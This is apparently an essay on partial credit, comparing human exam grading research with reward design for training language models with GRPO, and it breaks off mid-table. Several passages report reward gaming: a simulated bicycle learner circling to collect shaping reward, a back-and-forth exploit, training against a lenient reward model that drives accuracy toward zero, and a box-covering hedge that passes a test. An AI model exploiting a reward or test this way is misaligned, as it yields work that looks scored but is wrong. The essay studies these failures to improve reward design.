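Letting marks for some parts of an answer make up for an error in another can be dangerous if one part matters more than all the others. Suppose a trainee nurse has to calculate the volume needed to give a baby 0.5 mg of morphine from an ampoule that contains 10 mg per milliliter. The right volume is 0.05 ml. If the trainee sets up the division correctly but misplaces the decimal point and writes 0.5 ml, the answer is only one character off, but it is ten times the dose and could kill the baby. A points scheme with one mark each for the formula, the figures, the unit and the final number would still give the trainee 75%.

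Under a conjunctive rule, the trainee fails if the dose is wrong, and marks for method count only if it is right. The grader can still tell a trainee who fails that the method was sound.

Sadler gives a less drastic example, work that barely addresses the task. Good presentation can't make up for that, and giving credit for it misleads the student.

However, conjunctive rules are harsh when grading is unreliable. If a grader wrongly fails a sound answer on each criterion 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a sound answer to a task with six criteria will fail at least one 26% of the time. Under a compensatory rule, one such mistake would only lower the total.

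Mathematics contests give incomplete work far less than full marks without using separate criteria. In the Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, each problem is worth 10 points. Graders usually give 8, 9 or 10 to a proof that is essentially complete and 0, 1 or 2 to one that is not, and rarely anything in between. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each problem is worth 7 points, a contestant who makes real progress but has no proof typically gets 3 or less. Incomplete proofs score low because a proof that covers nine cases out of ten doesn't establish the theorem, which may be false in the tenth case.

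### How far graders agree

Partial credit needs graders who can recognize the same near misses, but studies of teachers' marking show poor agreement. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, describe a study from the 1910s in which 142 teachers marked two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. Nearly a century later, a similar study of teachers with special training in assessing writing found a range of 50 to 93. Individual teachers are also inconsistent over time. In 1930, 61 teachers marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark again.

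Jönsson and Balan ran an experiment with 24 Swedish teachers, whom they randomly assigned to two ways of grading four 12-year-olds' written English. One group graded each of a pupil's four texts as it came in during the semester, then used those grades to choose a final one. The other group received all 16 texts at once and gave each pupil a final grade without grading the texts individually. Agreement was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.60 and 0.41, respectively.

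The teachers in both groups put the pupils in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. They disagreed mostly about where one grade ends and the next begins. The sample was small, and the experiment is only indirect evidence for analytic rubrics because the first group split the work by assignment, not by criterion.

The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Jönsson and Balan cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, which found that most assessments with rubrics fell short of the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. A 2014 review by Brookhart and Chen was more favorable, provided that the criteria are clear and the graders are trained. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also reports that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways.

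*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, describes a study in which several examiners marked the same answers without seeing each other's marks. They agreed more on objective questions than on questions with points-based or levels-based mark schemes. Which of those two schemes produced more agreement depended on the subject. On whole exams, examiners had generally agreed more when the questions were structured and marked analytically than when they were essays.

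A better mark scheme can't remove all disagreement between markers. *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) found that most of the variation in reliability came from peculiarities of individual answers. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, by England's exam regulator Ofqual, lists four sources of disagreement. Two are errors: failing to follow the procedure and lapses of attention. The other two are uncertainty about what an answer shows and about what the question is meant to assess. In those cases, an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, so both 80% and 0 might be defensible for the sign slip.

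Graders can also agree on the total while disagreeing about the parts. With three criteria scored from 0 to 4, as in the analytic rubric above, only one combination of scores adds up to 12, but 19 add up to 6. Two graders can both give an answer 6 out of 12 while giving different scores on every criterion. Sadler gives this as one reason assessors often agree on a grade even though they score the criteria quite differently.

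### Do the criteria add up to a sound judgment?

Sadler's larger objection is that criterion scores can produce the wrong grade even if the grader gets every score right. The objection concerns open-ended work such as essays, designs and performances. Sadler excludes tasks where the criteria fully define quality, so the objection does not apply to the quadratic.

When grading open-ended work, experienced teachers sometimes find a piece brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it scores well on all of them. Sadler gives several reasons. One is that any list of criteria leaves some out. Published lists for written work typically have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50. Another is that criteria overlap when a grader applies them to real work, so the last few on a list may add nothing to the assessment.

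Adding up the scores for each criterion also leaves out how the criteria interact. An original thesis may be worth a lot in an essay that argues for it well and very little in one that doesn't, but a weighted sum gives it the same points in both. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and more than 40 larger combinations that could interact in this way.

When teachers notice that the total of the criterion scores doesn't match their overall impression of the work, they often adjust the scores until it does. The result looks like an analytic grade, but the criterion scores no longer provide separate evidence about the work.

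Sadler suggests a demanding test for a list of criteria. The list fails if anyone can find a clearly outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good.

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications that criticize rubrics and concluded that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticism was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. In *Revitalising rubrics*, Campbell and Bokhove (2021) argue that whether a rubric is suitable depends on its purpose.

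Panadero and Jonsson's criticism is fair for Sadler's observations of teachers, which came from conversations with colleagues. The argument about addition doesn't need such evidence, because a weighted sum cannot represent two qualities that matter only in combination, whatever the weights. But Sadler doesn't estimate how often this changes a grade, and if it rarely does, a rubric may still be the better choice. Sadler acknowledges that overall judgments also have well-known faults. Graders get tired, mark a mediocre essay down after a run of excellent ones, and let what they know about a student affect the grade. They also have no independent measure of the "true" grade to check either method against.

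### What students learn when partial credit is harder to get

Averill and colleagues designed their scale because they thought ordinary partial credit was teaching students the wrong thing. By their account, many students memorized solved problems, matched each exam question to the one it most resembled, and wrote out that solution with a few changes. Graders who gave marks for a "correct approach" had trouble telling this from real understanding, so students who did it often passed.

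Under the new scale, a near miss still earned 80%, but an attempt with a conceptual error, which might have earned many marks before, earned nothing. On midterm exams, graders first gave credit only for fully correct solutions. To get the 80%, students then had to find their own mistake and appeal in writing.

From 2016 to 2018, Averill and colleagues compared sections of the course that took the same final exam. One instructor taught the two control sections, of 53 and 107 students, with ordinary partial credit. The sections with the new model averaged about 15 to 30 points higher out of 100 on the final. The control instructor then adopted the new model, and their next class averaged 19 to 25 points higher than the two control sections.

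These are large differences, but the scale was only one of several changes. The control sections had graded homework and two midterms. The new sections had no graded homework, but students got a step-by-step guide for each type of problem and had ten or twelve midterm sittings, because they could retake every exam. Graders also marked everyone's final on the strict scale, which the control students were not used to. Averill and colleagues advise against making partial credit stricter without the other changes.

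*Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics* (Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon, 2020) compared two sections at Cornell University, one of 93 students graded on a strict scale and one of 114 given generous partial credit. Both sections' final exams were graded on both scales. The strict section averaged 51.5 on the strict scale and 67.5 with partial credit, while the partial-credit section averaged 46.0 and 63.9. Neither difference between the sections was statistically significant, although the difference on the strict scale came close (p = 0.051). A test of concepts showed no effect of which section students were in.

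The choice of scale lowered both averages by 16 to 18 points but changed the gap between the sections by only 2, so the strict marking of the final is unlikely to explain much of the gap at Michigan State. Ritz and colleagues think they got a weaker result mainly because they had fewer exams. They had only two midterms, and students could retake just parts of each, all within a little over a week. More students in the strict section than in the control section found the course more stressful than others they had taken. The comparison also has a flaw that favors the strict section, because an experienced instructor taught it and a novice taught the control section.

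Five Cornell students did report the change in habits that the scale was meant to produce. They said they now worked practice problems through to an accurate solution, whereas before they might have stopped when nearly done.

Retakes may account for a good part of the gains at Michigan State. *Practice Makes Proficient* reports a randomized trial with 539 calculus students. Those who could retake tests and received encouraging messages from their instructors showed higher proficiency on the final exam than those who got neither. The trial shows that retakes and messages together can raise results, but it can't separate their effects.

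Other courses have adopted mastery grading, in which students must fully meet each learning target and can try again if they don't. In *Mastery Grading in Calculus*, Ma, Morris and Wheeler (2025) followed 157 students at the University of Virginia. On a common final exam, the mastery sections averaged 78.3 and the partial-credit sections 79.0. The mastery students had started with lower placement scores, so they may have caught up. Among the least prepared students, those in mastery sections averaged 78.7 and those in partial-credit sections 73.5, but the second average comes from only 16 students.

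In the next calculus course, which used traditional grading for everyone, the former partial-credit students outscored the former mastery students, 81.7 to 75.5. But 22% of the original partial-credit group never reached that final exam, compared with 13% of the mastery group, and the difference between grading methods was no longer significant once Ma and colleagues took placement scores into account. By contrast, Davis's *Effect of Competency Grading in Statics and Mechanics of Materials Course* found that students at Boise State University got higher average grades in a follow-on course if the earlier course had used a method similar to mastery grading. *Mastery-based assessment in a proof-based mathematics course* describes one instructor who taught both versions of a course in the same semester and found no significant difference in exam scores.

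Stricter grading seems to affect weaker students most. *The Differing Impact of a New Assessment Framework on Student Success* covers 1,275 students at Michigan State, where a new grading model gives less partial credit than the old one. The average course grade was 2.34 out of 4 under the new model and 2.52 under the old one. Students who would have earned an A or B were largely unaffected. Those in the low C range either changed how they studied and succeeded, or scored well below 50% and had to repeat the course.

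After a zero, all of these students could read the worked solution, find their mistake and try a new version of the exam a week later. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. The better results under strict grading therefore come from a setting where students still learned something from failed attempts. Even for students, Hackerson, Slominski and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on why such grading should help, as they report in *Alternative grading practices in undergraduate STEM education*.

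### Coarse grades and effort

Economists have also studied whether students work harder for exact scores or for broad grades. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who choose how hard to work and care about their rank, with scores that depend on effort and luck. If students care mainly about rank, grades of A, B and C often motivate them better than scores from 1 to 100.

A simple example without luck shows how this can happen. A strong student scores 70 without effort and 90 with it, and a weak student scores 40 without effort and 60 with it. If the teacher announces exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the teacher instead gives an A for 85 or more, a B for 50 or more and a C below that, the strong student has to work to stay ahead, because 70 earns the same B as the weak student's 60.

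Working raises the weak student's rank only if some strong students get a B. Consistent with this, *Grading exams* also finds that when students' abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale is always coarse and gives fewer As than there are top-quality students. On such a scale, a student who narrowly misses an A gets no credit for coming close. The argument doesn't carry over to training, because a rollout doesn't choose how hard to work, even though GRPO also compares answers with each other.

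Even among students, the effect of coarse grades depends on what they want. A later paper, *Pass/Fail, A-F, or 0-100?*, models students who give too much weight to outstanding grades. In this model, exact scores make students work harder than is good for them, and coarse grades help by reducing their effort.

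## When does partial credit speed learning, and when does it hold a model at mediocre answers?

All-or-nothing grading gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares several ways of turning a rubric score into a reward for medical answers. Under pass/fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers (0.35%) received any reward, and answers with rubric scores of 92%, 89% and 88% received zero. Since the program compared answers in groups of six, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no rewarded answer and so gave no training signal. Under graded rewards, 62.2% of answers received some reward.

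*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards for this reason. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise attributes the main harm from identical scores to hard prompts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested partial credit on puzzles that no model could have seen before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by their colored tape, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. On one family of puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, and GRPO with all-or-nothing grading did not improve it. When they instead rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, the model began to improve, but it leveled off after about 100 training steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. It did learn to solve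 the whole family when they gave partial credit first and then switched to all-or-nothing grading. On a harder family, partial credit raised the share of tests passed a little before progress stopped, and no program passed them all.

Partial credit helped the model start learning but then left it stuck writing programs that passed only some of their tests. The same reward can have both effects because of how training divides reinforcement between common and rare answers.

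### Probability times advantage

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified version of training in which the model chooses among whole answers instead of writing one token at a time. The model assigns each answer a number called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of an answer = exp(its logit) / (the sum of exp(logit) over all answers)

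If the answers have nothing in common, so that raising one logit leaves the others alone, training changes each logit at a simple rate:

growth rate = probability × advantage

An answer's advantage here is its reward minus the average reward over everything the model might write. The answer's probability matters because the model produces common answers more often, which gives training more chances to make them more or less likely.

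Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, a near miss with probability 0.30 and some other wrong answer with probability 0.69. The correct answer scores 1 and the other wrong answers score 0. If a near miss scores 0.5, the average reward is 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16. If it scores 0, the average is 0.01.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage, near miss scores 0.5 | Growth rate | Advantage, near miss scores 0 | Growth rate |
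|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | +0.84 | +0.0084 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Near miss | 0.30 | +0.34 | +0.102 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| Other wrong answers, combined | 0.69 | −0.16 | −0.110 | −0.01 | −0.007 |

If the near miss gets half marks, the correct answer's advantage is more than twice the near miss's. But the near miss is 30 times as common, so its logit grows 12 times as fast as the correct answer's. If the near miss gets no marks, its logit falls and only the correct answer's rises.

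The correct answer's logit rises under both schemes, but its probability may not, because probabilities depend on how the logits compare. Suppose the wrong answers are 69 different ones with a probability of 1% each. If one follows the equations forward in small steps with half marks, the near miss reaches 90% after about 35 units of time, and the correct answer falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600. After 100 units the near miss is at 97%. With no marks for the near miss, the correct answer passes 50% at about the same point. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters.)

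Training would make a near miss with half marks less likely if correct answers became more common than wrong ones, as it would in a group of rollouts. But the near miss takes probability from both, so the ratio between them changes little. There is one correct answer for every 69 wrong ones at the start, and still only one for every 59 when the near miss reaches 90%.

Giving the near miss less credit would help in this idealized setting, because the correct answer's logit grows faster than the near miss's when the near miss is worth less than about 0.06. GRPO largely cancels this benefit, because 92% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and in those groups the amount of partial credit makes no difference.

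Sampling also weakens the case for giving near misses no marks. The equations assume that every update takes the correct answer into account, however rare it is. In practice, under all-or-nothing grading, the model learns nothing from the 92% of groups that contain no correct answer. With half marks, only about 5% of groups would have identical scores and so provide no training signal. All-or-nothing grading moves the model in a better direction here, but only when a group contains a correct answer.

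### How long can the delay last?

Shang and colleagues turn the mechanism into a theorem. It assumes:

- a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers;
- a softmax policy whose answers are unrelated, in the sense that a push on one does not move another's logit;
- exact gradients, meaning that training knows every answer's probability and reward and has no sampling error;
- one best answer, one near miss that scores above the model's starting average, and other answers that all score below it.

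The theorem compares two ways of training the same model, one in which the near miss keeps its middling reward and one in which it gets the lowest reward available. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, keeping the middling reward delays the point at which the average reward gets close to the maximum. This delay grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer at the start.

The delay can be this long because training barely changes the model once it writes the near miss almost every time. The average reward is then almost equal to the near miss's mark, so the near miss's advantage is close to zero. The correct answer still has a large advantage, but its probability has become so small that it grows very slowly.

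In the detailed version of the theorem, if p is the starting probability of the best answer, the time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) when the near miss keeps its reward, and at most proportional to 1/p when it doesn't. Making the best answer a million times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds by a factor of only about 3. "Arbitrarily long" therefore describes what happens as p approaches zero, and we can conclude little from the theorem alone about a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. The real delay can be far longer, though, because the first bound is only a minimum.

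The detailed version also assumes that the near miss starts with at least about 90% of the probability. Neither the example above, with 30%, nor Shang and colleagues' simulations, with 50%, meet that condition. In the simulations, the best answer starts at 5%, 10% or 15%, and the rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the near miss and −1 for everything else. The model still concentrated its probability on the near miss and stalled, for longer when the best answer started out rarer. The same happened when the simulations used sampled answers instead of exact gradients.

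A reward that varies more at the start of training can still lead to slower learning. This undercuts a common argument for partial credit, that graded scores give the model more to learn from because they vary more than all-or-nothing scores. In the example, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.24 with half marks and 0.10 without. In the theorem, too, the reward that leads to slower learning starts with the higher variance, which collapses once the model has settled on the near miss.

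### When the near miss resembles the right answer

A sign slip and a correct solution to the quadratic are hardly unrelated, since they share nearly every token. Shang and colleagues represent such overlap by giving each answer a list of numbers, its feature vector, from which the model computes the logit. The similarity of two answers is the inner product of their vectors: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Each answer now moves every answer that it resembles:

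growth rate of the correct answer = the sum, over all answers, of probability × advantage × similarity to the correct answer

Suppose all the vectors in the example have length 1 and the near miss has a similarity of 0.5 to the correct answer. With half marks, the push on the near miss adds 0.5 × 0.102 = 0.051 to the growth rate of the correct answer's logit. This raises the rate from 0.0084 to 0.059, so most of the growth comes from the near miss. If the similarity is −0.5, the same push subtracts 0.051 and the correct answer's logit falls.

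The near miss stops helping the correct answer once the average reward exceeds the near miss's own reward, because its advantage then turns negative. From that point, training lowers the near miss's probability, which also pushes down the correct answer's. Shang and colleagues prove that the model still learns the correct answer without the long delay if the similarity between the two answers is greater than the near miss's similarity to itself and less than the correct answer's similarity to itself. The proof also requires some milder conditions.

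When the similarity between the near miss and the best answer is negative, the delay is even longer than when the two are unrelated. From some starting points the model never gets past the near miss, even though some parameter settings would make it give the correct answer nearly every time. As expected, in simulations that started with a 5% probability of the best answer and 50% of the near miss, the model stalled when the two were unrelated, stalled for longer when the similarity was negative, and reached the best answer without stalling when it was positive.

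They also prove that if the two answers are similar enough, a low mark for the near miss can permanently stop the model from settling on the correct answer. Their condition can hold only if the near miss scores lower than the other wrong answers, so the result doesn't apply to all-or-nothing grading, which gives all failures the same score. Under that grading, the upward push on the correct answer is at least as strong as the downward push on the near miss, and the correct answer always gains on it. The result is a reason not to penalize near misses more than other failures, which a grader might do by penalizing confident mistakes but not blank answers.

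Nobody chooses these vectors in a real language model, so we can't tell from the theory which near misses resemble the correct answer. For the quadratic, a reasonable guess is that rewarding the sign slip also makes the right solution more likely, because it uses the right formula. An answer of 2.8 and −0.4 estimated from a sketch of the curve is much closer to the true roots, but practice at sketching doesn't teach the formula.

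### Two constraints, half a point each

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added the same pair of instructions to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word.

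They trained the model with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both constraints and 0 otherwise. Each of the 1,000 training steps used 16 prompts with 96 responses per prompt, compared with eight in the earlier examples.

When the model started much better at one constraint than the other, it learned only the easier one with half points but could learn both with all-or-nothing grading. When the two constraints were about equally hard for it at the start, both rewards worked well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results with their own pairs of constraints.

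However, all-or-nothing grading was unreliable. In the setting where it beat half points, it taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs, and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because of tiny variations in how the chips carry out the arithmetic. A developer would be choosing between a model that learns half of the task and about a 50% chance of one that learns all of it. All-or-nothing grading is probably the better choice for a developer who can do several runs and keep the best, since two independent runs would succeed at least once about 75% of the time.

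An appendix reports cases where partial credit did not stall learning. One pair of constraints required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. Another required the model to start with a verb and to count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. In both pairs, the model was much better at one constraint from the start, so the theory suggests it should have stalled. With half points, it learned both constraints quickly. With all-or-nothing grading, it learned both constraints in one pair but failed on the other pair. Such failures often occurred when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start.

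A gap in difficulty is therefore only a warning sign. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and published those that showed representative behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often a gap leads to a stall.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Researchers were adding rewards for progress, and finding that this could go wrong, long before language models existed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

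Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth forever, at 1 point per round trip, earns more than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. Give every state a number, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Then add to the reward for each move:

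γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the bonus is the change in potential. If each position in Klassen's row has a potential 3 points higher than the one before it, a step forward still gains 3 but a step back now loses 3. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

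Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form never change which behavior is best, however poor the estimates are. They also proved that any other kind of added reward makes the wrong behavior best in some tasks. Wiewiora later showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for programs that learn by estimating the value of each action, the potentials have the same effect as better starting estimates.

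It would be convenient if this guarantee covered half marks for a near miss. With γ = 1, adding up the bonuses over a whole answer shows why it doesn't. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and leave

total bonus = potential of the finished answer − potential of the prompt

The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt. The first must be too, or the bonus would favor some endings over others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual form of this rule, that the potential of every final state must be zero, and credits it to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

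For the quadratic, a developer might assign a potential of 0 to the prompt, 0.3 to a solution that has chosen the formula and 0.6 to one that has found 49. The solver with the sign slip earns 0.3, then another 0.3, and loses 0.6 on finishing, for a total of zero, the same as a blank page. A solver can keep half marks for a wrong answer only if that answer ends with a higher potential than other wrong answers, and then the guarantee no longer applies. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone has the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a learner can't collect the bonus repeatedly, but that the bonus can still change which course of action is best.

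Potentials add the same total to every answer, so they have no effect in the simplest form of GRPO. They can make a difference only in methods that reward separate parts of an answer. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes one such use, basing the potentials on a prediction of how much the model has left to write. These potentials spread the signal over individual tokens without rewarding short answers for being short.

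The guarantee also covers only what is best in the end, whereas Shang and colleagues study how long a model takes to get there. With half marks for a near miss, the correct answer still scores highest, yet the model in the worked example gets stuck. *ScopeIF* (2026), which trains models to follow detailed instructions, gives graded credit for violated constraints but ensures that each fully satisfied constraint brings a clear jump in reward. This prevents accumulated partial credit from outweighing fully satisfied constraints. A model could still stall, as the one in the worked example does despite a jump of 0.5 between the near miss and the correct answer.

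### What decides the outcome?

The number of attempts matters as much as the model's success rate. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, each training step drew 1,536 responses. If a model satisfies both constraints one time in a thousand, a step of that size has a 79% chance of containing at least one full success, which the model can learn from under all-or-nothing grading. A step of 64 responses has only a 6% chance. A lone success in a group of G responses has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 9.7 in a group of 96. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve Sudoku puzzles from images, warns that such a large advantage may reinforce a lucky success that the model can't repeat.

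How much the gap between an easy part and a hard part matters depends on whether the model can learn them separately. Suppose it gets the easy part right with probability a and the hard part with probability b, and that progress on one doesn't affect the other. With half a point for each, the logit of the hard part grows at a rate of

0.5 × b × (1 − b)

With all-or-nothing grading, success on the hard part pays only when the easy part is right too, so the rate is

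a × b × (1 − b)

Giving half a point for each part teaches the hard part five times as fast as all-or-nothing grading if the model gets the easy part right 10% of the time. If it gets the easy part right 90% of the time, all-or-nothing grading is 1.8 times as fast. The two methods are equally fast when that rate is 50%. GRPO lowers this break-even point because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With half points, variation in the easy part increases that standard deviation, which weakens the training signal for the hard part. In a large group, the break-even point falls to about 14% when the model gets the hard part right 2% of the time.

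In this calculation, the hard part keeps improving under either reward. A lasting stall like the one in the worked example happens only when the model has to give up some of its success on the easy part to try the hard one. Even without this conflict, a run can end before the hard part has come up often enough for the model to learn it. The constraints that the model learned together under half points may have been ones it could pursue separately, but Shang and colleagues did not test this.

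In Sudoku, the parts of an answer can conflict, and one wrong digit can make the rest of the grid impossible to complete. *AdaC-GRPO* tried rewarding the share of correct entries and found that this reinforced answers that followed the rules locally but broke them across the whole puzzle. Fixing such a grid may mean changing many of the entries that were rewarded, so *AdaC-GRPO* used all-or-nothing grading of the solution instead.

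The evidence on shared methods comes from practice problems. Before training a model on their hard Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues trained it on one of two easier families of about equal difficulty. One family required programs that detect patterns in the colored tape, as the hard puzzles do, and the other required programs that read the tape as a binary number. The model solved nearly all of the hard puzzles after practicing on patterns, but never got beyond a low success rate after practicing on numbers. Rewarding near misses differs from assigning easier problems, but both depend on what the model learns carrying over to the full task.

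Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same with a different task. The model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its arms. With ten arms of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, and all-or-nothing training failed. So did two methods that reward individual steps, because they score a step by whether it raises the chance of eventually reaching the goal, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Using a stronger model to judge the steps produced nonzero rewards, but the policy ended up repeating itself. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test partial credit based on the answer itself, such as a mark for each correct point on the path, so their experiment isn't evidence against it.

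Mixing in easier networks with five arms of five points did work, with grading still all-or-nothing. Other easy networks did not help. When the added networks had only two arms, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which solves a two-armed network but rarely a ten-armed one. When the arms were only two points long, the model learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to turn back from a dead end. In both cases the average reward leveled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

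## How can closeness to the right answer be measured, and what does a model do when it is unsure?

Rewarding a near miss helps most if it shares a method with the right answer, but graders can rarely check this directly. They use a stand-in, such as the distance between two numbers, the overlap between two texts or another model's rating. Each stand-in gives high marks to some useless answers. The choice also affects what a model learns to do when it is unsure, because some measures give a hedge a higher average score than any answer that could be right.

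### Numbers, texts, formulas and boxes

For numerical answers, a developer first has to choose how to measure distance. The trainee nurse who misplaced a decimal point was off by only 0.45 ml, but that was an error of 900%. Percentages work well in this case, but they make low guesses safer, because a positive answer that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount.

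*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks first. It compares three simulated forecasters of a volatile asset price. The statistician knows the process behind the prices and forecasts the true average for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. The pessimist's average distance from the actual price was also slightly smaller, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because most prices were low and a few were very high. The statistician ranked first when the distances were squared before averaging.

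Text similarity compares the words or characters of an answer with those of a reference. If the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure", then "The drug raises blood pressure" matches four of its five words but means the opposite. "It reduces hypertension" shares no words with the reference but is correct. Text similarity is safer when the exact characters matter, as with the spelling of a name.

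For formulas, a program can compare structure. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, wrote 500 physics problems whose answers are formulas. Their program simplifies the model's formula and the reference, then turns each into a tree in which every number, variable, function and operation is a node. It counts the fewest nodes one must insert, delete or replace to turn the reference into the model's answer, and divides by the number of nodes in the reference. The result, r, determines a score out of 100:

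- 100 if r is 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

Adding or removing a whole branch of more than five nodes carries a smaller penalty than editing its nodes one by one, because a missing term in a sum is often a single mistake.

The formula for kinetic energy, mv²/2, has six nodes: the multiplication, 1/2, m, the power, v and 2. A model that answers mv²/3 has one node wrong and scores 43. The answer mv³/2 gets the same score, even though it has the wrong units for energy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores units and treats all nodes equally. The same error also lowers the score less in a longer formula.

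Qiu and colleagues report that their score improves "sample efficiency" by an average of 204% over right-or-wrong scoring, so that 500 problems distinguish between models about as well as 1,500 would otherwise. This result concerns testing models, not training them, and the figure is probably too high. The method compares the standard error of each model's score with the score itself, so adding 50 points to every model's score would look like an improvement. Partial credit also raises scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 49.4 with it and 36.7 without.

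A fairer measure is the number of standard errors separating two models. If the two models' errors are independent, the published figures imply a gain of about 20% on this measure for the pair Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and about 70% for a weaker pair, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The larger gain for the weaker models fits the earlier calculation that a middle score adds the most information about solvers who are far from full marks.

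Graders usually score a model's box around an object in a picture by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box just beside the object and a box in the far corner of the picture both score 0. This measure can also reward a model for not choosing. Suppose the model must mark one of two people standing side by side, whose boxes are the same size. A box around both people scores 0.5 whichever person is correct, so it always passes if the grader counts 0.5 as a pass, as many tests do.

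### Scores from another model

A developer can avoid these formulas by using another model to score the answers. One option is a reward model, trained on pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested one on 750 answers to math problems that are hard to check with a program, often because the right answer can be written in several ways. With a pass mark of 1, it accepted 92% of the correct answers but 46% of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while the strictest accepted only 10% of the correct ones.

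Training with the reward model alone could sharply reduce accuracy. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and kept climbing. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. On easily checked problems, the same reward model raised accuracy to about 80%, where it stayed.

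Tao and colleagues propose HERO, a hybrid method in which a rule-based checker first sorts the answers to a prompt into right and wrong, and a reward model then ranks answers only within each class. Wrong answers get scores from −α to α and correct ones from 1 − β to 1 + β, with the lowest-rated answer in each class at the bottom of its range and the highest-rated at the top. For easily checked problems, α and β were both 0.05, so wrong answers scored at most 0.05 and correct ones at least 0.95.

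With these narrow ranges, standard GRPO reinforces near misses only in groups with no correct answer. In those groups, the size of the range makes no difference, and the model learns from the reward model's ranking at full strength. If even one answer in a group of eight is correct, the group's average is above 0.05, and training pushes every wrong answer down.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems with each reward. Before this training, it scored 48.2% on the easily checked tests and 47.1% on the others.

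| Training problems | Test problems | Checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
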